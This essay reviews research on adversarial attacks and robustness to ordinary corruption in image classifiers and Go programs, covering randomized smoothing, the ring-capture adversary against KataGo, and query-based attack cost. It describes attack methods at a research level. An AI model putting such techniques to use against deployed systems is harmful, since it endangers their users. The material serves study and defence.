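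The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy copies, not from the clean photograph. If we corrected all the flat-boundary model's errors within a distance of 5 from the clean photograph, the error rate in noise would stay at 1%, because noise with a typical length of 5.54 almost never lands that close. But the error nearest to the clean photograph would now be at a distance of 5 instead of 0.23. The theorem would still hold, because the noisy copies would be as close to errors as before. Errors in noise therefore do not logically imply an attack near the clean photograph. That inference depends on measurements of trained networks, and MNIST is a case where it fails.

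Ford and colleagues also measured the distance that the theorem does bound, by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. In all five networks, errors were about as far from the noisy images as the error rates allowed, so the distance could increase much only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, most of the distance gained through adversarial training came from this reduction in errors.

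The link also offers a way to check defences against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had disrupted the calculations that attacks rely on without removing the errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have given their inventors reason to doubt them.

### When noise tests find nothing

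In practice, a tester can't conclude from an error-free noise test that no attack exists nearby. On a flat boundary the inference is valid in principle, but the error rates involved are too small to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a photograph's error rate is below 3 in 10 million, a tester would need to run about 10 million noisy copies without an error.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this a paradox of apparent stability. They draw noise evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around an input at distance $d$ from a flat boundary, and prove that the chance of crossing it is at most

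$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - d^2/r^2\right)^{n/2}$$

for $n$ coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and a ball five times as wide as the shortest attack is long, this comes to about 3 in $10^{28}$.

They then trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The typical network classified about 96% of test images correctly, and an attack could fool it on about 90% of them. For each image that the attack could fool, they also tried 2,000 random changes. At least one succeeded on only 0.2% of these images when the changes were up to twice as long as the attack, on 2.6% at up to five times the length, and on 41% at up to ten times.

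The last figure is much higher than the theory allows. If the boundary were flat, each random change ten times as long as the attack would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of success, so 2,000 tries should almost never produce an error. Either the boundary curves towards the image or the attack missed a nearer error. If the boundary is flat, an error roughly 40% closer would explain the result. But on two standard ImageNet networks, whose images have about 150,000 coordinates, noise ten times as long as the attack succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of attackable images.

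This is the geometry that Ford and colleagues describe, applied to the case where a tester finds no errors. The two groups disagree about the value of training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors farther away, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy and barely reduced the share of images that an attack could fool. Both findings can be right, because an error that moves from a distance of 0.1 to 0.3 is still well within an attacker's reach.

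Some proofs that attacks exist do not involve noise. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, construct classification problems on which any network of a fixed size, given enough data, is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to at most two coordinates makes it fail near some of the data. Yet some network of a different size is both accurate and stable. The theorem holds for inputs with as few as two coordinates, so attacks do not always depend on high dimension. However, the problems are specially constructed, and the theorem does not show that recognising photographs is one of them. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, points out that every proof that attacks are inevitable has assumptions, and a designer can escape its conclusion by breaking one of them. For theorems about high dimension, this might mean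 reducing the number of dimensions that a network effectively uses.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the relation between noise and distance into a guarantee, by changing how the system answers. They run an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an image and return its most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the ordinary classifier is right on a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

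$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier.

The proof asks how much damage an attacker could do by moving the image by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The error set contains a fraction $1-p$ of the original cloud. Of all the sets of that size, the one that gains most from the move is a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to it. Even in this worst case, the fraction of correct answers is still

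$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up.

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a radius of 0.23, which is the same distance at which the linear model had to have an error. The proof assumes nothing about the network being smoothed, and Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

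The guarantee reduces accuracy, because stronger noise hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guarantee out to that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. These distances are small, since a change of length 1 can alter a thousand pixels by only 8 steps out of 255 each.

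Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this chance rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and favours methods whose guarantees are certain. That objection seems too strong, and the computing time is a better reason for concern. When all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number cuts the chance of a false guarantee from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million at the same radius.

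Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that tight guarantees still typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. The network usually has to train on noisy images too, or the guarantees shrink sharply. Their version runs the network once, treats most of it as linear near the image, and calculates how noise would spread through it. This cuts the computation for a guarantee nearly tenfold in standard tests, and makes it up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But $p$ now comes from an approximation instead of a count, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the approximation.

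Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority vote, is the best evidence that resistance to noise and resistance to small attacks are closely related, because it converts the first into a guarantee of the second. That guarantee doesn't extend to a network that classifies each image only once, even if the network passes the same noise test.

### Between average and worst case

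Corruption robustness averages over noisy copies, and adversarial robustness depends on the single worst change. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define a standard in between. They choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as a failure only if more than that fraction of its altered copies go wrong. For a model $h$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a random change $\delta$, the failure rate is

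$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\,[\,h(x+\delta) \ne y\,] > \rho\,\Big].$$

The hypothetical photograph from earlier, with one bad copy in a million, passes the standard at a tolerance of 1%. At a tolerance of zero ($\rho = 0$), the standard is almost as strict as a worst-case one, and excludes only errors that random changes have zero probability of hitting.

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training sacrifices accuracy to deal with a few rare events. This argument is good if the changes to the input are random, as with sensor noise, but poor if an attacker is searching for those rare events. If the decision boundary is flat, a model that is allowed to err on 1% of Gaussian noise samples with $\sigma = 0.1$ can have an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original input.

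*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this kind of robustness, using 229 models. The table gives its results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. The noise shifts each coordinate by a random amount up to the stated limit, with every amount equally likely.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct in noise up to 0.03 | Correct in noise up to 0.12 | Correct under strong attack |
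|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The half-space formula makes the noise-trained network's two scores compatible, even though the network looks like a clear case of one weakness without the other. If the boundary is flat, an image with an error rate of 0.9% in the milder noise would be only about 0.04 from it. An attacker who may shift every coordinate by 0.03 can move the image about 1.7, some forty times as far, so 99.1% accuracy in the noise is low by this measure.

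*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", while training for robustness to noise does not bring robustness to attack. However, the noise results behind the first claim include only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and the adversarially trained network started with fewer of them. When all images are counted, the adversarially trained network correctly classifies about 84% of copies in the milder noise, compared with about 93% for the noise-trained network. In the stronger noise, the adversarially trained network does better, at about 80% compared with about 66%.

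*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness for a newer method, using the overlap between two distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other on inputs that the model handles badly. Most of the bound's terms cancel, which leaves a simple argument about the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If the model gets an image wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average loss over noisy copies is $m$, the model therefore gets at most a fraction $m/0.69$ of them wrong.

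For training, they generate attacked images but give less weight to the most extreme ones, and they report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. The bound is more useful against accidents than against attacks. An average loss of 0.007 guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%, but guaranteeing the rate of 3 in 10 million from the earlier example would require an average loss of about 0.0000002.

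### Beyond Gaussian noise and small changes

Weather and new cameras change images differently from Gaussian noise. The isoperimetric inequality depends on noise that varies independently in every coordinate. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together and depends on only a few quantities, such as its density. When only a few quantities vary, the large gap between the size of a typical change and the distance to the nearest error disappears, as it did with three coordinates. A failure in fog is therefore much weaker evidence that a tiny attack exists than a failure in Gaussian noise.

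Training on noise also does not protect a network from other natural changes. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, and it classified 57% of very noisy test images correctly. When the same images were saved as compressed JPEG files, it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly see the difference. Training on noise and adversarial training both made networks less accurate on foggy images.

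Many attacks are not small changes either. Altering a single pixel by its full range already has a length of 1 on the scale Cohen and colleagues use, so a sticker that covers a hundred pixels can far exceed the largest radius they report. Distance between images doesn't apply to prompt injection, or to the attacks Higham lists in which someone tampers with a network's parameters.

Finally, attack vulnerability depends on how easy errors are to find, not just on whether they exist. Random search doesn't work in high dimensions, as Sutton and colleagues show, but an attacker with the network's parameters doesn't need it. In their linear model, a single calculation of how the loss changes with each pixel gives the best direction of attack. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate that direction, unless an attack on a stand-in model happens to transfer. Estimating it by nudging one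 coordinate at a time takes about 3,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,000 for a standard ImageNet one. A company can therefore make its model harder to attack by limiting how many queries a customer may send, even though the model's errors stay the same.

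## Can a trained system have one weakness without the other?

Systems that are both brittle and vulnerable to attack are common. The best example of a system that is easy to attack but reliable in ordinary use is a Go program that plays better than any human but loses most of its games to a specially trained opponent. It is less clear whether a system can be brittle but hard to attack. Some image classifiers resist attacks that make small changes to an image but do badly in fog, though an attacker who could make larger changes would still fool them. The best candidates for a system with neither weakness come from games simple enough to play perfectly.

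An ordinary image classifier has both weaknesses. Ford and colleagues tested a standard network that classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity, fell to 53% on images with randomly corrupted pixels and 51% on images with glass blur. Such networks also misclassify almost every image under a strong attack.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

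In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

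Wang and colleagues trained Go programs, called adversaries, only to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore assume that an attacker can run the network on any position but cannot see its parameters. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

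The first adversary took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, so the adversary could end the game while ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost every game.

They trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at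 which KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone.

KataGo had been widely used since 2019 for practice and for analysing games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Three years of play by enthusiasts and professionals is a fairly demanding test of ordinary reliability, yet it did not reveal a flaw that an amateur could exploit once someone explained it.

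The flaw was also hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun to start a small share of its practice games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a copy of KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design.

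| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries won by capturing rings. The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the third row won only 4% of its games when the program searched 4,096 visits per move, and each defence that trained on a particular adversary's games reliably beat that adversary. But training a new adversary against the May 2024 version took only 9% of the computing that went into KataGo.

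### Are the Go losses just brittleness?

One could object that KataGo loses these games because the attacker drives play into unfamiliar positions, and failing in unfamiliar positions is what brittleness means. KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives some support for this in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. He estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. KataGo has to count the empty points next to a group of stones, because a group with none left is captured. Wu suspects that the network passes running totals from stone to stone, which works when the group branches like a tree but counts the same points repeatedly when the group closes into a loop. If so, the method fails so rarely in normal games that training would do little to correct it.

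Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He attributed the shortcut partly to convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The vision transformer isn't built that way, so its losses count against that part of the explanation. The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause.

However, unfamiliar play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that played at random, stayed near the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves. Such games look nothing like KataGo's practice games. The edge player won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search, but none of these programs did well once KataGo used even four visits of search per move. But an earlier version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, was brittle. Without search, it lost every game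 to the random and edge players.

The rule against early passing stopped nearly all of these losses, even when KataGo played without search. The ring attack still won all 1,048 of its games against the protected KataGo without search. So a simple repair largely removed a form of brittleness but left the program just as easy to attack.

Tseng and colleagues found another attack that is even harder to explain by unfamiliarity. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that similar shapes occur reasonably often in real games, where they are harmless because the moves came in a different order. The shape is therefore familiar, but the combination of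 shape and rule that makes it dangerous is rare.

By May 2024, rings were no longer new to KataGo either, since it had been training on them for well over a year. Wu answers that there are enormously many kinds of ring position, depending on the size of the ring, what is inside it and which other groups are in danger, so training covers only some of them. This is reasonable, but it makes the objection hard to test, because anyone who divides positions finely enough can describe any loss as unfamiliar.

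Whether the losses count as brittleness therefore depends on how much weight rare positions get. One option is to weight each position by how often it occurs without an attacker. If dangerous rings occur in one game in a thousand, and KataGo loses every such game, its win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary users would notice no brittleness, but an attacker can produce such a ring in most games.

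The other option is to count every legal position equally. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move from every legal position. If anything short of perfect play counts as brittle, then KataGo is brittle, and a program can hardly have one weakness without the other, because an opponent may be able to steer towards any position that the program mishandles. But perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every Go program would be brittle. Izza and Marques-Silva's definition has the same problem, since it makes every useful classifier brittle. Weighting positions by how often they occur is more useful, and with that weighting KataGo is vulnerable but not brittle.

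Tseng and colleagues use the term "human-robust" instead of "brittle". A program is human-robust in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill could not take over some of its decisions at any point, without hindsight, and consistently and intentionally do much better. In Go, the environment is a set of opponents. None of the defended programs is human-robust against adversaries that can be trained with reasonable resources, since an amateur can avoid the fatal mistakes virtually every time. The same program might be human-robust against ordinary opponents. The definition covers both attack vulnerability and brittleness, but a tester still has to examine each environment separately.

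Agents that play smaller games are also open to attack. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removes some legal moves from agents that learned games such as simplified poker by playing against themselves. The situations in which moves disappear are either random or chosen by a trained adversary. In Kuhn poker, a very simple form of the game, one agent's average reward fell from −0.16 to about −0.3 within 2,000 games of the adversary's first removals, and did not recover over the next 13,000 games even though the agent kept training. A defence based on random removals left the agents with an average reward of −2.64 under attack, no better than the −2.45 they got with standard training, given the wide margins of error. Practice with random removals gave little protection against deliberate ones, as with image classifiers trained on noise.

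### Resistant to small attacks but worse in fog

Adversarial training should show whether making a model more resistant to attack also makes it more robust to ordinary corruption. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy over many kinds of corruption from 76.3% to 80.9%. Accuracy rose from 51% to 80% under glass blur, but fell from 90% to 73% under fog and from 92% to 77% under reduced contrast.

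The results at the mildest and most severe of the five levels show whether the adversarially trained network is more brittle or just less accurate overall. The averages alone can't distinguish the two, because the network also starts from a lower accuracy.

| Training | Contrast, mildest | Contrast, most severe | Fog, mildest | Fog, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 85.7% | 94.9% | 76.6% |
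| Adversarial | 86.7% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 44.2% |
| On random noise | 90.5% | 19.4% | 91.5% | 38.0% |

When contrast was reduced, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's fell by 31. In fog, the drops were 18 and 43 points. Adversarial training therefore made the network harder to attack but more brittle to these two kinds of change. The network trained on noise lost even more accuracy when contrast was reduced, although it had the best overall average of the three, at 81.2%. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the network most affected by low contrast.

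*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency patterns form fine detail. Random noise has much of its energy in the high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly alter the low ones. Adversarial training and noise training teach a network to rely less on fine detail. The network then copes better with changes to that detail but worse with changes to the broad patterns it now depends on.

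The clearest example is the adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small changes to its images of handwritten digits. It classifies 98.4% of clean digits correctly, but only 27.5% of digits with "pepper" noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network is brittle by Lohn's definition because it works very well within its bounds but very badly outside them.

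A brittle system is hard to attack only under a narrow threat model, in which the attacker cannot produce the conditions that make it fail. Few attackers can make fog on a motorway, for example. But an attacker who may corrupt scattered pixels can add the noise, and anyone who uploads a picture can reduce its contrast first to exploit the networks that fail at low contrast. The Go case is stronger evidence that a system can have one weakness without the other, because it needs no such restriction on the attacker. The adversary beats KataGo using only legal moves.

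### Misleading backgrounds

A model can fail when fog changes how a picture looks, but it can also fail when a clue it relied on in training no longer predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, most water birds in the training set appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model can do well in training by looking at the background, and then misclassify a duck in a forest. Researchers call the background a spurious feature and the bird the core feature.

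Adversarial training can make this problem worse. Moayeri and colleagues described the trade-off between adversarial and distribution robustness in 2022, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises when it occurs. It appears when the attack's total size is limited, measured as straight-line distance or as the sum of the absolute changes. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the trade-off appears only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one.

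Wang, Pan and Wang looked for cases where the effect reverses. They modelled each feature as two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and measured how far apart the clouds are relative to their spread. They trained a simple linear classifier, used it to generate attacked training data, and trained a second classifier on that data. They then tested the second classifier on data where the background gave no information about the bird.

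Training on attacked data could reduce the classifier's reliance on the background when the attack could change each coordinate only by a limited amount. This happened under a broad range of conditions when the link between bird and background was only moderately strong. It also happened when the link was very strong, provided that the bird was easier to recognise than the background.

To illustrate the second result, suppose the centres of the bird's two clouds lie 3 units either side of the midpoint, and the background's lie 1 unit either side. An attack that can shift each feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class reduces the bird's distance from 3 to 2.5, a loss of one sixth, and the background's from 1 to 0.5, a loss of half. The background is now a much worse clue, so the new classifier relies more on the bird. If the background starts at 3 and the bird at 1, the same attack makes the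 new classifier rely more on the background.

These experiments all used synthetic data. Wang, Pan and Wang got similar results when they repeated them with standard adversarial training, but photographs of birds are much more complex than two clouds of points. Still, the model shows why no general rule connects the two kinds of robustness. Whether training on attacked data helps or hurts in a new environment depends on which clues the data contain and how easy each is to learn.

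### Systems with neither weakness

A Connect Four program that chose an optimal move from every legal position would be neither vulnerable to attack nor brittle, because no opponent, however strange or clever, could reach a position that the program mishandled. Exact solvers can play this way, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* uses one to evaluate the moves of trained agents. But solvers are not trained, and an agent that learns by self-play may win nearly all its games and still miss optimal moves.

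For larger games, the best candidates are programs trained to approximate a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't do worse on average than the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Programs built with such methods have beaten professional poker players and learned Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. Wang and colleagues suggest these methods as alternatives to ordinary self-play, as do Tseng and colleagues, but neither group trained adversaries against them. A program that only approximates an equilibrium might still have flaws like those that went unnoticed in KataGo for three years.

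### Shared and separate causes

Two weaknesses can have a common cause even if some systems have only one of them. The best-known argument for a common cause is the theory of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated its main experiments and argued that the theory covers only some attacks.

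A feature $\phi$ in this theory is a function that gives an image a score for each class. Let $\phi_y(x)$ be the score it gives image $x$ for the correct class $y$. The feature is useful if this score is high on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\phi_y(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

and robustly useful if the score stays high after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \phi_y(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma.$$

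A non-robust feature helps the network on ordinary photographs, but a tiny alteration to a photograph can remove or reverse the feature.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of an aeroplane, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a car, and labelled it "car". They did the same to every other image, shifting each label to the next class, so that cars became "birds" and so on. A new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

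Everything a person can see in the altered images points to the wrong answer, so the new network must have learned to recognise cars from the tiny alterations rather than from visible shapes. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also accompany cars in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice them. On this theory, a network fooled by an adversarial example is not malfunctioning, because it is responding to a pattern that is normally good evidence but that an attacker has faked.

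The same patterns could also make a network brittle if they disappear in new conditions. Ford and colleagues argue instead that a network's errors on inputs with random noise are enough to explain why attacks succeed, whatever patterns the network uses.

These explanations are compatible. The noise account describes where the errors are, and the features theory suggests why training puts them there. Both also fit a broader idea from research on changing data, that models rely on superficial regularities that hold in the training set but fail elsewhere. On this view, an adversarial example is the worst case of such a failure. The results for fog support this idea. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on fine detail, but the network may then rely on other regularities that fail in other conditions.

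Crawford and colleagues argue that some adversarial examples instead exploit blind spots of one trained network that correspond to no pattern in the data. They call these adversarial bugs. To tell the two kinds apart, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the attack probably used a real pattern, because all the copies learned from the same data. If their answers hardly change, the attack probably exploited a bug.

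Crawford and colleagues score this by dividing the change in the copies' average output by the typical difference between genuine images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies treat the altered image as a different kind of object, and a score near 0 means a bug. The method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same patterns, which may not be true for every design. They also expect many attacks to fall between the two kinds.

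In tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, many successful attacks that made very small changes exploited bugs, but most attacks used real patterns once the attacker could make larger changes.

Bugs better explain how a system can be easy to attack without being brittle. Crawford and colleagues applied the slight crops, rotations, flips and colour changes used in ordinary training to two sets of attacked images. Images from a standard attack kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time, but 86% of the images designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label. Weather or a new camera would rarely trigger an error that a slight crop removes, though an attacker can still aim for it.

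Bugs may also need a different fix. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks parameter settings where small adjustments barely increase the error, protects specifically against bugs. If bugs contribute little to brittleness, this method should make a network harder to attack with very small changes to its input without making it much more accurate in fog.

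## Is an easily attacked model like a car whose brake fluid can be drained?

Lohn's argument for separating attack vulnerability from brittleness is about a car, not a trained system. Lohn puts it in a single sentence, which expands into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who knows cars and can get to one can easily disable it by draining the brake fluid.
2. This does not make cars brittle.
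3. So a system can be easy to attack without being brittle.

Lohn doesn't give enough support for the second premise, that cars aren't brittle. He only reports that people don't consider them brittle. Brakes work by fluid pressure, so a car with no brake fluid is outside its bounds and cannot stop properly, which looks like brittleness by Lohn's own definition. The best reason to think cars aren't brittle is that they hardly ever lose all their fluid by accident. Modern cars divide the brakes between two hydraulic circuits, so one leak leaves some braking power, but a saboteur can empty both. The premise is therefore true if we weight each condition by how often it occurs without an attacker. Under the same weighting, the Go program KataGo is vulnerable but not brittle.

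If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, because one counterexample refutes the claim that everything easy to attack is brittle. But the two properties could still be closely related in neural networks. Every easily attacked network might be brittle, even though an easily attacked car is not. The argument also doesn't show whether brittleness makes a system easy to attack.

To show that a model can be vulnerable to attack without being brittle, Lohn needs an example of one. He writes in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers, that all machine learning models are open to attack. If he is also right that standard image networks decline only gradually outside their bounds, those networks are vulnerable but not brittle, and his argument doesn't depend on the car. His claim about gradual decline is disputed, though, so KataGo is the safer example.

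### Damaging the car or altering the road

Draining a car's brake fluid damages the car, whereas an adversarial example changes a model's input and leaves the model intact. Draining the fluid is more like tampering with the model or the software around it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives an example in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2020). Researchers had printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun. Schneier points out that someone who hacked into the system could just swap the labels "gun" and "turtle". He considers this far easier, and it would work even on a model that resisted every adversarial example.

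Swapping labels fits Lohn's comparison well. It is trivial for someone with access and it ruins the system, but we can't learn from it whether the model is brittle, because it would ruin a perfect model too. But an adversarial example succeeds only if the model gets that input wrong.

On the road, the closest equivalent to an adversarial example is a doctored sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask why anyone who wanted driverless cars to crash would design a subtle alteration to a stop sign when it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

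Hiding a stop sign is an easy attack on the input of human drivers as well as models, but nobody calls drivers brittle for missing a sign they cannot see. This suggests a better version of Lohn's argument, though it still doesn't cover stickers. A model that mistakes a stop sign with a few stickers for a speed limit sign has the information that the driver lacked, and people read the same sign correctly. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether dirt or peeling paint would cause the same mistake.

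*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces attack vulnerability and brittleness to one cause. It describes the patterns that models learn as "relatively brittle", meaning that a model may fail completely on data even slightly different from its training data. An attacker exploits this by adding something the training data never contained, such as tape on a stop sign. On this view, a successful attack is a symptom of brittleness, so the comparison with brake fluid is wrong.

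This explanation probably fits some attacks but is too general. Most mild degradations reduce image models' accuracy only a little, so a small difference from the training data is not usually enough to make a model fail. The explanation also doesn't fit the attacks that Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, which are poor evidence of how a network would perform in bad weather.

The Belfer Center's historical example shows that people are open to input attacks too. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used inflatable tanks to convince German reconnaissance that they would invade elsewhere. But the inflatables had to look like tanks to a person, whereas a few stray marks may be enough to fool a model.

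### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues also help to answer whether brittleness makes a model easy to attack. They argue that most research on defences assumes an attacker who can make only tiny changes to a randomly chosen input. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

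An attacker with this much freedom can use the mistakes a model makes anyway. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack," in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. If a model misclassifies 5% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who can keep submitting new ones needs about 20 tries on average. If the model does much worse in poor light, the attacker can turn off the lamp and need fewer tries. People with no apparent expertise fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that classifies pictures as hot dogs or not, with everyday objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

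So brittleness makes a model easier to attack when attackers can choose the input freely. This is consistent with the brake-fluid argument, which is about whether a model that is easy to attack must also be brittle.

Resistance to small changes gives little protection against such attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence within the limits on pixel changes it was designed for. When Gilmer and colleagues removed those limits for background pixels but kept the digit legible, the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also made the network misclassify it, after a median of six tries and without access to the network's parameters.

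Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds a qualification that supports separating the two properties. He argues that the frequency of a model's errors matters most on ordinary inputs, but that for security it also matters whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by other models. A rare error that an attacker can reproduce at will makes a model much more vulnerable but barely more brittle.

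### How many victims an attacker can reach

The ease of draining brake fluid is a poor measure of the danger, because a saboteur has to repeat the work on each car. The table compares this attack with three others, including a remote hack of a Jeep in 2015.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Possible victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining brake fluid | The car | Each car | One car at a time |
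| Doctoring a road sign | The input | The sign | Every passing car that misreads it |
| Hacking a Jeep remotely | Commands inside the car | A wireless connection | Many cars with the same fault |
| Submitting an altered image to an online model | The input | The public service | Services that use the same or a similar model |

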